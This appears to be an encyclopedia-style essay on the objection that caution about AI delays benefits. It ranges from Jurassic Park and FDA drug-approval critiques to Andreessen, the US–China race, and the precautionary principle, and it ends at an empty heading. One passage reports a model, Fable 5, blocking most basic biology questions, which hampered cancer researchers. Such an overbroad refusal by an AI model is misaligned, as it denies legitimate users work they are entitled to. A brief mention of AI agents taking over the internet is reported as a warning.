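# The objection that caution about AI delays beneficial progress

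## The Jurassic Park line and the objection that turns it around

In the 1993 film *Jurassic Park*, the mathematician Ian Malcolm tells John Hammond, the owner of an island theme park of cloned dinosaurs, that his scientists were "so preoccupied with whether or not they could" make the animals that they "didn't stop to think if they should." People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often quote the line. The delay argument is the reply that they spend too long asking whether society should build a technology, and that meanwhile the cures, economic growth and safety improvements it would bring arrive late or never, and people die who could have lived. Critics of drug regulation made the same complaint about medicines long before anyone made it about AI, and much of the argument's vocabulary comes from them.

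### The lunch on the island

Hammond has brought Malcolm to the island along with two experts on extinct life, Alan Grant and Ellie Sattler, because his investors have grown nervous. The investors' lawyer, Donald Gennaro, has forty-eight hours to inspect the park and can close it if the visitors are not convinced. The park does get a safety review, but only after the animals have hatched.

Malcolm makes his remark during an argument at lunch. In David Koepp's script of December 1992, which Jurassic Park Wiki reproduces, his complaint is broader than his famous line. He says Hammond's people needed no discipline to gain their power. In his account, they read what others had done, took the next step as fast as they could, and had a patent and a plastic lunch box on sale before they knew what they had. Sattler separately worries that nobody understands an extinct ecosystem well enough to assume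 they can control it.

Hammond complains that Malcolm is denying his scientists credit for doing things that no one could do before, and Malcolm answers with his famous line. Hammond then says that condors are close to extinction and that Malcolm wouldn't object if the island held a flock of cloned ones. Finally, he calls Malcolm's attitude "Luddite", after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, and asks, "how can we stand in the light of discovery and not act?" This is the film's wording as quoted in Ari Schulman's *Jurassic Generation* (The New Atlantis, 2013), and the script's differs slightly.

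The condors are the closest the scene comes to the modern delay argument, because they may die out while people deliberate. Malcolm answers that dinosaurs are different, because nature selected them for extinction and humans did not wipe them out with deforestation or a dam. The Catholic site Word on Fire finds this decisive and says that Hammond has no answer, but he could have replied that Malcolm's distinction only makes dinosaurs a poor use of cloning. It does not weaken the case for cloning condors, and a general rule against cloning would stop both.

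In Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990), Malcolm makes a harsher version of the speech. He says that scientists care about accomplishment and "never stop to ask if they should do something." They dismiss the question as pointless because somebody else will do the thing if they don't. That excuse is missing from the film's lunch scene, but it is familiar in arguments about AI. The novel's Malcolm is also less of an environmentalist. He scorns the idea that people could destroy the planet, as Jonathan Miltimore points out in FEE's *What Dr. Ian Malcolm Understood about Our Planet* (2019). He tells Hammond that the planet will outlast any folly of ours, and adds, "We are in jeopardy."

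Michael Crichton faced the delay objection himself. Scott (2026), in *How Jurassic Park Author Michael Crichton Felt About Critics*, quotes a Playboy interview in which Crichton recalls people telling him that his stories were "diminishing the ability of science to progress." He called this "baloney" and pointed to the natural history museums that were putting on Jurassic Park shows. Schulman also credits the film with much of his generation's enthusiasm for science. This is decent evidence that a cautionary tale can make people keener on its subject, but it doesn't show whether the tale slowed any particular line of research.

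### Quoting Malcolm and answering him

Most people who apply the line to AI are on Malcolm's side. In *Welcome to the AI dystopia no one asked for* (2024), Allison Morrow wrote for CNN that his speech would fit the AI debate without the dinosaurs, and that technology companies were behaving like children who had found their father's gun. The sceptics she describes want companies to ask whether a product is a good idea before selling it, but they do not want to smother AI. *Fear, Learning, and Luddites* (2025), in The Scholarly Kitchen, argues that the question "not just can we, but should we?" should guide every technological leap, and cites the historical Luddites in support.

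Schulman, himself a critic of biotechnology, thinks the film's fame has hurt people like him because it lets their opponents easily dismiss any warning as a cliché. He also thinks it encourages too much fear of unintended consequences, even from technologies such as nuclear power, which he regards as demonstrably safe.

Some writers reject the film's lesson outright. Yglesias (2022), in *We should build Jurassic Park*, calls it one of his favourite films but says that it promotes "an unfortunate anti-progress worldview." A comic essay in MEL Magazine reaches the same verdict from the plot. Hammond left his security systems to a resentful, underpaid programmer and ignored the game warden, who wanted the velociraptors destroyed. On this reading, bad management caused the disaster, so the next park should be managed better, just as people do not give up roller coasters after a couple of accidents.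 The essay's point is serious despite the jokes, but it holds only if people can still build another park after the first one fails.

Matthew Yglesias did not go on to oppose caution about AI. In Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, he agrees that technology has done more than almost anything else to improve human life. The fallacy is to infer from this that each new technology is good, when cheaper ways of making fentanyl are technological progress too. He considers it "self-evidently risky" to try to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. *Technological progress isn't always good* (Yglesias 2026), published four years after the dinosaur essay, adds that optimists have been right in the great majority of disputes, but that nearly all of those disputes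 come from the industrial societies of the past 250 years. Ships that could cross the Atlantic were a catastrophe for the Inca. So a person can want the dinosaur park and still want AI companies to slow down, and the delay argument about AI has to be based on facts about AI.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the delay argument looks like this:

1. AI will bring large benefits.
2. Caution postpones those benefits.
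3. The postponement costs more than the harm that caution prevents.
4. So caution is wrong.

The claim that AI's benefits are large is empirical, and the evidence includes trial results for drugs that AI helped design, productivity figures and accident rates. The claim that caution delays those benefits is also empirical, though people often treat it as obvious. Testing it would require comparing places that restricted a technology with places that did not. It would also require finding out what else was delaying the benefit, since a later AI model release makes little difference to a cure that is waiting for hospital trials.

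Weighing the harm from delay against the risk of disaster involves both facts and values. Suppose AI would save *B* lives a year and caution delays it by *T* years. The delay then results in *B × T* deaths that AI would have prevented. Suppose the caution also lowers the probability of a disaster by *p*, and the disaster would kill *H* people. The caution then saves *p × H* lives on average. The delay argument works only if *B × T* is larger than *p × H*.

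In an invented example, AI would save 100,000 lives a year, and a two-year delay would remove a one per cent chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people. The delay would lead to 200,000 deaths and prevent 100,000 on average, so the delay argument holds. If the disaster would instead kill all eight billion people alive, the same caution would save 80 million lives on average, 400 times the number lost to delay, and the argument fails. But if AI could also prevent every death, of which there are roughly 60 million a year, a two-year delay would lead to 120 million deaths and the argument would hold again. The answer depends on how good and how bad people think AI could be, which is partly why intelligent people disagree so much about it.

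The last of these cases is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reasoning in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary human mortality. His calculation takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. The mathematician Olle Häggström remarks in *Full speed ahead* how unlike Bostrom this is, since his earlier work put so much weight on people in the far future. No experiment can show whether the person-affecting view is correct or the impersonal view, which counts the total good a choice produces. On the impersonal view, the loss from extinction also includes all the lives that would have followed, so *H* grows far beyond eight billion.

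The conclusion also depends on a moral assumption, that the right policy is the one with the smaller expected loss. Many people doubt this. They may think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, or object to a company imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. Someone with either view could accept all the numbers and still favour caution.

### How long a delay

The *opportunity cost of delay* is *B × T*, the benefits lost because a technology arrives later than it could have. Bostrom used the phrase in the subtitle of an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste". This loss depends heavily on *T*, which varies greatly between kinds of restraint.

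A *pause* is a temporary stop to the development or deployment of a technology. In 1974 genetic engineers asked colleagues for a moratorium on potentially dangerous work with DNA, and in March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) compares the two and finds that in both cases a fairly specific concern soon became a stand-in for all sorts of political, social and even spiritual worries. This matters for how long a delay lasts, because it is easier to tell when a specific concern has been met than when a general unease has. A pause can also come late in the process. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprints Bostrom's phrase for this, "swift to harbor, slow to berth."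 For many of the cases he models, he advises moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

*Pacing* means slowing improvements in AI capabilities, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Benefits still arrive, but somewhat later, and the loss is the difference between the slower path and the faster one. A *ban* is a prohibition with no set end date. The lost benefits keep growing until somebody repeals it, so the delay argument is strongest against a ban. An opponent of caution who attacks a six-month pause by citing the losses from a ban is using the wrong length of delay, *T*. Supporters of a pause who cannot say what would end it have a similar problem, because they cannot show that the delay would be short.

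### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who decides whether to allow a new technology can err by allowing something harmful or by blocking something good. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, have written about these errors for decades. They usually call the first type 1 and the second type 2, but the labels can be confusing because a 2018 column in The Daily Signal reverses them.

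Being stricter usually means fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other, so the right balance depends on how much harm each does. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok describes how Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo calculated this balance for clinical trials. The usual standard allows at most a 2.5 per cent chance that a trial passes a treatment that does not work. For pancreatic cancer, where about one patient in a hundred with late-stage disease survives five years, they calculated that the best figure would be 27.9 per cent, because such patients lose little by trying a drug that fails. The same method gave 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the usual standard.

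These calculations assume that people can recover from a mistake. A harm is *reversible* if people can notice it, stop it and return to roughly where they were, and *irreversible* if they cannot. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a site that campaigns against the agency, uses this distinction to suggest that blocking something good may be a worse mistake than allowing something bad. When the FDA lets a bad drug through, patients fall ill, doctors investigate and the company pays, so the error tends to get corrected. When it blocks a good drug, nothing visible happens and the error can last for years.

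That is a fair point for most medicines, but it fails for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential), because nobody would be left in a position to correct anything. Some smaller mistakes are irreversible too. For example, a company that publishes the full workings of a dangerous AI model cannot get the copies back. Delay also does irreversible harm when patients die waiting for a drug, but a society that has waited too long can still decide to go ahead.

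### Why the victims of delay are hard to see

The FDA's critics explain the agency's caution with a story about a boy called Tommy. If a new drug makes him gravely ill, television crews film him in hospital, reporters interview his parents, and the officials who approved the drug face the blame. If Tommy instead dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never learn that the drug existed. Tabarrok says such people lie in an "invisible graveyard." The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made the general point in 1850, in *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*. He argued that a law has one effect that appears at once and others that people must foresee, and that a bad economist looks only at the first.

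Officials respond to the victims they hear about. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in 1974, said he could not find one case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a drug, a remark that The Last Chance of Freedom's *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims* (2018) repeats. In 1976 the agency approved a swine flu vaccine that temporarily paralysed a small number of people. Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, recalls that the press and Congress attacked the agency. AIDS patients were an exception among people harmed by delay, because they knew what they were waiting for and organised to demand it.

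This is a good reason to look for the harms of delay, which nobody will report unprompted, but it doesn't show how large they are. Caution also has invisible beneficiaries, since a person saved from an accident by a safety test can't know it. The incentives also differ between medicines and AI. An FDA reviewer earns nothing when a drug sells and may lose their career if it kills people, whereas a company deciding when to release its own AI model makes money by releasing it and may lose customers to a rival if it waits.

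## How politicians, investors and AI companies make the argument

Public speakers rarely set out the delay argument in steps. Some say that slowing AI kills people who could have lived. Others say that a country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't, or that the people asking for caution are insincere or stand to profit from it. Only the claim about deaths is the delay argument. The claim about losing a race could be true even if AI never cured anybody, and the claim about motives could be true whether AI is safe or dangerous.

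### "A form of murder"

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. It opens with "We are being lied to" and lists the supposed lies, including that technology takes jobs, increases inequality, ruins the environment and corrupts children. On AI, he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and that a death "is a form of murder" if someone blocked an AI that could have prevented it. The causes of death he thinks AI could fix include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*.

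Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen, and that Andreessen would be a star guest at Schumer's AI forum the following week. Andreessen's firm still promotes the essay, and in January 2026 it reposted a conversation about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

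The accusation is literally false, because murder involves an intention to kill and people who want to slow AI don't want patients to die. But Andreessen may only mean that causing a death by delay is as bad as killing, and that claim has serious philosophical support. In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels imagined two men who will each inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other goes in to drown his, but sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man no better than the first, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. If he was right, people who delay a cure can't defend the delay by saying that nobody killed the patients.

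The second man in Rachels's cases wanted the boy dead and could have saved him at no risk to anyone. An official who delays an AI system because it might be dangerous is trying to prevent harm, and releasing the system could put people at risk. But a government that imposes a pause also stops other people from helping, which the second man did not do. A closer comparison is someone who blocks an ambulance. If the patient dies because of the roadblock, most people would hold whoever blocked the ambulance responsible.

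Suppose a police officer stops the ambulance because its brakes seem to be failing and the road ahead is full of pedestrians. Even if the patient dies and the brakes turn out to have been fine, few people would call the officer a murderer, because this roadblock, unlike the first, had a good reason behind it. So Andreessen can't use the word "murder" to show that caution about AI is wrong, because the word only fits if the caution was already unjustified.

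His claim also implies that people who merely fail to speed up a cure are killers. A programmer who leaves a medical AI company to write video games, or an investor who funds the games, may delay a cure as much as a regulator does, but almost nobody thinks that either has killed anyone. Failing to speed up a cure is therefore not the same as killing. Forcibly stopping someone else from delivering a cure can come close to killing, but only when the cure would very probably work and there is no good reason to stop it. The manifesto's "any deceleration" covers far more than that, including a week's delay to finish a safety test.

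The passage also leaves out the people AI might kill. In the earlier formula, Andreessen counts *B × T*, the lives lost to delay, but ignores *p × H*, the lives that caution saves on average. If preventing a life-saving AI system is murder, rushing out a lethal one seems at least as bad, since the company's own product would do the killing. The disagreement is then about how dangerous AI is. In an essay four months before the manifesto, Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. That argument would make *p* very small for that kind of disaster, but not for accidents or for people who use AI as a weapon.

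Critics at the time mostly objected to Andreessen's description of his opponents. The reviewer at 404 Media thought he was "fighting a strawman", because most reasonable people like technology in general. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, called himself a techno-optimist too, but replied in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that optimism means working for a good future, not declaring one inevitable. The straw-man charge is fair for the manifesto's opening, since hardly anyone believes that technology is on the verge of ruining everything. It is less fair for the line about deceleration, because the open letter of March 2023 had asked laboratories to slow down, and its signatories owed the public some account of what would be lost in six months of delay.

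A milder version of the accusation has lasted better. *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, summarizes it: if superintelligence really can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is "essentially letting people die." The guest, Emilia Javorsky, a physician who lost her father to cancer over a decade ago, disputes the premise rather than the morality, and argues that the companies are using a false promise to justify a dangerous race. This answers the delay argument better than complaining about its tone, because delay does much less harm if AI cannot do what its makers promise.

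### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, has an unusually strong reason to want AI to advance quickly. At 20 she learned that she carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Carriers' risk of breast cancer rises to one in four by age 40. Her mother also carries the mutation and was diagnosed with breast cancer at 45. In June 2026, when Pierson was 35, she wrote in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* that surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier.

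Pierson also knows one of the people making the promises, Dario Amodei, who became her mentor when she was a student and he was researching early screening for cancer. He went on to co-found and lead Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade and might reduce cancer deaths by 95 per cent.

She nevertheless hopes for delays, for two reasons. The first is that she doubts the cure is close. AI does best where it can generate endless data and experiment freely, as in chess, mathematics and coding. Cancer data are finite, and they come from experiments and clinical trials whose speed is limited by biology. She also thinks researchers have yet to make full use of existing AI, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

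Her other reason would apply even if she were wrong about that. She writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if all it did was cure cancer. But the same systems will affect jobs, surveillance and warfare, and she thinks institutions are unprepared. She would wait longer for the medical gains if that gave society time to adapt.

Her example is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model that month. The company feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons, so at first it blocked answers to most basic biology questions. This made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down altogether. The fast release led to a shutdown, and cancer researchers were among those who lost access.

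Some people who want AI to go fast have drawn a similar conclusion. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up the position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." This challenges the second step of the delay argument, that caution postpones the benefits. Caution could speed progress if hurried releases cause accidents that lead to restrictions much harsher than the original caution. The Fable 5 shutdown shows that this can happen, but it lasted only a couple of weeks, so it doesn't show that hurrying usually loses more time than it saves.

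Pierson's essay is a good answer to anyone who thinks only healthy people are in a position to be cautious, but she can't speak for all patients. She is free to accept a greater risk of cancer for herself, but a pause would impose the same wait on people who have weeks to live and would choose differently. Someone who believed Amodei's figure of 95 per cent could also agree with everything she says about institutions and still think the wait would do too much harm.

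### Losing the race

JD Vance, the US vice-president, gave the best-known version of the race argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, adding that it would be won by building. He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

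President Donald Trump made the same argument in September 2026, when Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He conceded that guardrails were possible, but said that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would never happen.

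David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former "AI czar", said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could cost it that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He wants a single federal rulebook. Trump had earlier made a similar complaint about state laws, writing in a post that a company can't be expected to get fifty approvals every time it wants to do something (quoted in Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). Someone who objects to fifty sets of rules for this reason could still support one strict set.

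People often confuse the race argument, which is about who ends up with the power, with the delay argument, which is about what the world loses while it waits. If advanced AI decides wars or lets one government dominate the others, then falling behind is a disaster for the loser even if *B*, the number of lives AI saves each year, is zero. Similarly, a country could have good reason to fear that its enemy would build nuclear weapons first, even though nobody expected those weapons to cure diseases.

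The two arguments also conflict. If Sacks is right about the lead, and the United States stopped work completely while China continued at full speed, the world would get the same AI about six to nine months later. The *T* in the delay argument could then be no more than about nine months. A cancer drug designed with Chinese AI would work just as well on American patients. This estimate is too simple, since Chinese companies may learn a good deal from American models and Beijing might keep its best systems to itself. But a speaker who says that China will soon catch up needs to explain why an American pause would hold back cures for decades.

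The best case for the race argument is that a country with a lead of six to nine months would lose all of it by pausing alone for a year. The loss might be irreversible, because a government that had pulled ahead might never let its rivals catch up. Even if both sides agreed to pause, neither could be sure that the other would keep its promise. On this view, even a fairly large risk of accidents could be worth accepting.

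How strongly that argument counts against caution depends on how long the delay lasts. In November 2026 Anthropic said that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) to help improve the next, and Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is short compared with six months, although the delays would add up if companies waited after every new model. The argument also assumes that winning the race is safe. If nobody can control the system being raced for, the country that wins will be the first to have an accident with it.

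Amodei accepts much of the race argument. He opposes a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, also accepts much of the argument but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China." Whether having a rival is a reason to keep going therefore depends largely on whether China would agree to a deal and whether anyone could check that it was complying.

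China called the companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Governments denounce each other's ideas for many reasons, but this is an odd response if the plan would hand China the lead, as the American argument claims. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) argues that the Trump administration is nearly alone in wanting AI to accelerate with no ground rules from governments, and that even the Chinese leader Xi Jinping takes a contrasting position.

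The administration has not always acted on its own argument either. In June 2026 it halted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that it had to rely on export control law because the United States has no law specifically about AI safety. The administration evidently thought this short pause was worth the lost ground, so its quarrel with Amodei is partly over how large the danger is and who gets to decide when to stop.

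### "You don't need anyone's permission"

Other replies to the September proposal criticized the people making it. Sacks said it smacked of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules of their own industry to suit themselves. Large AI companies can afford lawyers, auditors and months of testing, but a new company may not be able to, so a rule that looks like a burden on the leaders can protect them from competition. Vance had made the same point in Paris, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

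This suspicion is reasonable, and one can test it by reading the rule. A rule that made every developer buy an expensive licence would favour companies that are already rich, while a rule that applied only to the few companies training the largest models would burden the leaders and exempt most newcomers.

On social media, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he told a conference by telephone that the whole thing was a hoax. His complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Sacks thinks the companies want rules because the rules would help them, while Trump thinks the rules would destroy them and so finds the request suspicious. Both could be partly right if mild rules would help the companies and strict ones would ruin them, but somebody would then have to specify which rules the companies are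 asking for.

Sacks offered a third motive. He told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", because they would face enormous claims for damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He may well be right. But liability for harm is supposed to make companies careful, and if fear of lawsuits has led them to want more testing, the law is working as intended. This motive also gives them a reason to actually slow down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a hoax.

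The most direct challenge is that a company worried about its own product can stop making it. Sacks wrote that he would support any company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening, "but stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." A week later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said much the same on Fox News. According to *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), an article in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed Business Insider's account, he argued that a company which truly believes it is building something unsafe should stop and doesn't need anyone to force it, and that the government already has the tools to deal with such problems.

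The companies answer that stopping alone would achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) relays Anthropic's statement that a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. If two companies both think the race is dangerous, each would most like both to slow down and would least like to slow down alone, because it would lose customers and influence while the other kept building. Companies with those preferences will keep racing and will also ask the government to make everyone slow down. This is not hypocritical, just as it is not hypocritical for a fisherman to support a catch limit and keep fishing until there is one.

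An insincere company would also keep building while asking for rules, perhaps because it expected never to get them. So the fact that these companies haven't stopped is poor evidence of whether they are sincere.

Their answer has a weak point, though. If two companies each had a one per cent chance of causing a disaster, one of them could nearly halve the total risk by stopping. That company can deny this only if it thinks that stopping would make its rival more dangerous, or that a less careful company would take its place. Any company can believe this about itself. The belief is also close to the excuse that Malcolm mocks in Crichton's novel, that somebody else will do it anyway.

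Amodei can reply that Kratsios has misdescribed his view, because he does not think AI is bound to be unsafe. He thinks companies can build it safely if they go more slowly, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic has also partly done what Kratsios suggested. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027.

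Any company may slow down on its own, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint promise to release products more slowly can look like a cartel. Amodei therefore asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that rivals could coordinate on safety. Sacks's remark about permission is right about a company that acts alone, but it doesn't address the joint action Amodei had proposed. Someone who thinks that firms should solve the problem without regulation has a particular reason to want that legal obstacle removed.

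David Karpf, a long-standing critic of the technology industry, shares Sacks's doubts about Amodei's motives but disagrees with him and the White House that companies should be left to regulate themselves. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he notes that Amodei was very worried about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the sale of the company's shares to the public. Karpf thinks Amodei is right about the danger of a commercial race, but argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can never be fully aligned, so the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. Amodei compares independent monitors inside his company to bank supervisors, and Karpf answers that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties.

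### What the speakers stand to gain

Nearly everyone in this debate has something at stake. Ravi Kumar S, for instance, who wrote *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026) for TIME at the end of September, is chief executive of Cognizant, which helps other businesses install AI. A month later he told investors that four lines of work arising from AI were a "multibillion-dollar opportunity" for the company, Gandharv (2026) reported in *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*.

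| Speaker | View of a slowdown | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Against | His firm invests in technology companies |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | Against; thinks the risks are overblown | Nvidia designs the chips that AI companies buy |
| Ravi Kumar S | Against | Cognizant sells AI services |
| Donald Trump and JD Vance | Against | They want credit for economic growth and for leading China, although voters were souring on AI before the 2026 midterm elections |
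| David Sacks | Against a government-led one | He is a technology investor and helped to write the policy he defends |
| Dario Amodei and Sam Altman | For, if rivals join in | Rules could hold back newcomers and reduce the risk of lawsuits, but slower releases could cost sales |
| Emma Pierson | For | Faster medical progress might save her life |

Amodei's interest is the hardest to judge, because caution may cost his company sales but may also help to promote it. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that an expensive race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading when it announced its waiting period in November, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that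 investors did not expect the policy to ruin the company.

These interests don't show that anybody is wrong. Anyone can check an argument's premises and reasoning, whoever makes it. Andreessen would profit if the world decided that AI prevents car crashes, but accident records will show whether it does. If an interest were enough to refute an argument, nearly every argument in the table would be refuted, including those on opposite sides.

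A speaker's interests matter more when others can't check the claim. Amodei has warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. His warning rests partly on what he has seen inside his own company, so it is reasonable to ask what he gains by making it, though it would be better to let outsiders examine the evidence. Sacks's estimate of the lead over China needs similar care, because a small lead strengthens his case against regulation.

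It is also too easy to find a bad motive. Critics can call an AI company greedy if it opposes regulation and accuse it of regulatory capture if it asks for regulation. Because one accusation or the other is available whatever the company does, neither is much evidence about the company. Evidence from employees below the executives helps somewhat. In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development. Many of them probably own shares in their employers, so they aren't disinterested, but it is hard to believe that more than a thousand people were all plotting against smaller competitors.

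## The precautionary principle and its critics

If caution and haste can both kill people, someone has to decide how much evidence of danger justifies holding a technology back. The precautionary principle is a family of answers that share the idea that a serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has proved it. Its supporters often cite asbestos. Regulators used to disregard possible harms for lack of scientific proof, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, and by the time researchers had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was too late to prevent much of the damage. Critics of the principle cite the patients in Tabarrok's "invisible graveyard", who died because regulators delayed drugs that could have saved them.

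### A weak version and a strong one

Governments adopted the best-known weak version in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* bars states that face "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against it. A government may still do nothing because a measure is too expensive or wouldn't work, but not merely because scientists are unsure.

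The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further than Rio. It called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically." It left out Rio's requirements that the damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective, and it moved the burden of proof from the public to the activity's proponent. Applied to AI, the Rio version would stop a government from rejecting a cheap safety test just because experts disagree about the danger, while the Wingspread version would make the company show that its model was safe.

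The Wingspread version doesn't make clear how much the company would have to show. In *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, Clarke (2009) points out that it is weak if proponents only need evidence that the benefits exceed the costs, but very strong if they must prove that there is no risk of serious harm. Hardly anything would pass the stronger test. A 1994 European conference on the seas was more explicit, declaring that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety is sufficient to stop it.

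### Why a strong rule can forbid everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version, which he considers a truism. He objects to a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that this rule is useless rather than too cautious, because regulation creates risks too. If a government holds back a new drug for years of testing, some patients may die waiting, so the rule forbids holding it back. The rule also forbids selling the drug and every compromise between the two.

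One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In 2001 officials considered cutting the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. Each year, the stricter limit would cost over $200 million and save between five and 112 lives. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells containing even more arsenic. A rule against taking any risk of poisoning people would prohibit both keeping the old limit and adopting the new one.

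Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on one danger at a time. They also dislike losing something more than missing an equal gain. A death caused by a new technology counts as a loss, while a death the technology could have prevented seems like part of ordinary life.

His argument supports the delay argument less than it might seem to. Someone who says that nobody should slow AI because doing so might kill people is applying the strong precautionary principle to caution itself, as Andreessen does in his line about deceleration.

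The philosophers John Weckert and Jim Moor tried to defend the strong version by arguing that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good, so avoiding a technology's harms should come before securing its benefits. Clarke replies with the case of a well-meaning passer-by who is about to set off a bomb by accident. Knocking him out with a rock seems right if nothing else will stop him, even though it harms an innocent man. Ranking duties also doesn't help when both options cause harm directly.

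A better reply is that a strong precautionary principle need not demand zero risk. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Noah Sachs argues that its purpose is to shift the burden of proof, so that firms research the risks of their products before anyone gets hurt. American drug law already does this, and the FDA still approves new medicines every year. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a company has a reason to investigate its product if it must show that the product is safe, but may prefer not to know the risks if it can sell the product until somebody proves harm.

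Sunstein's argument works against the rule he describes, but not against the Wingspread version with a sensible standard of proof. To set that standard, however, regulators have to ask how many people would die because of a stricter standard, which is the sort of comparison Sunstein wanted them to make.

### Learning from mistakes

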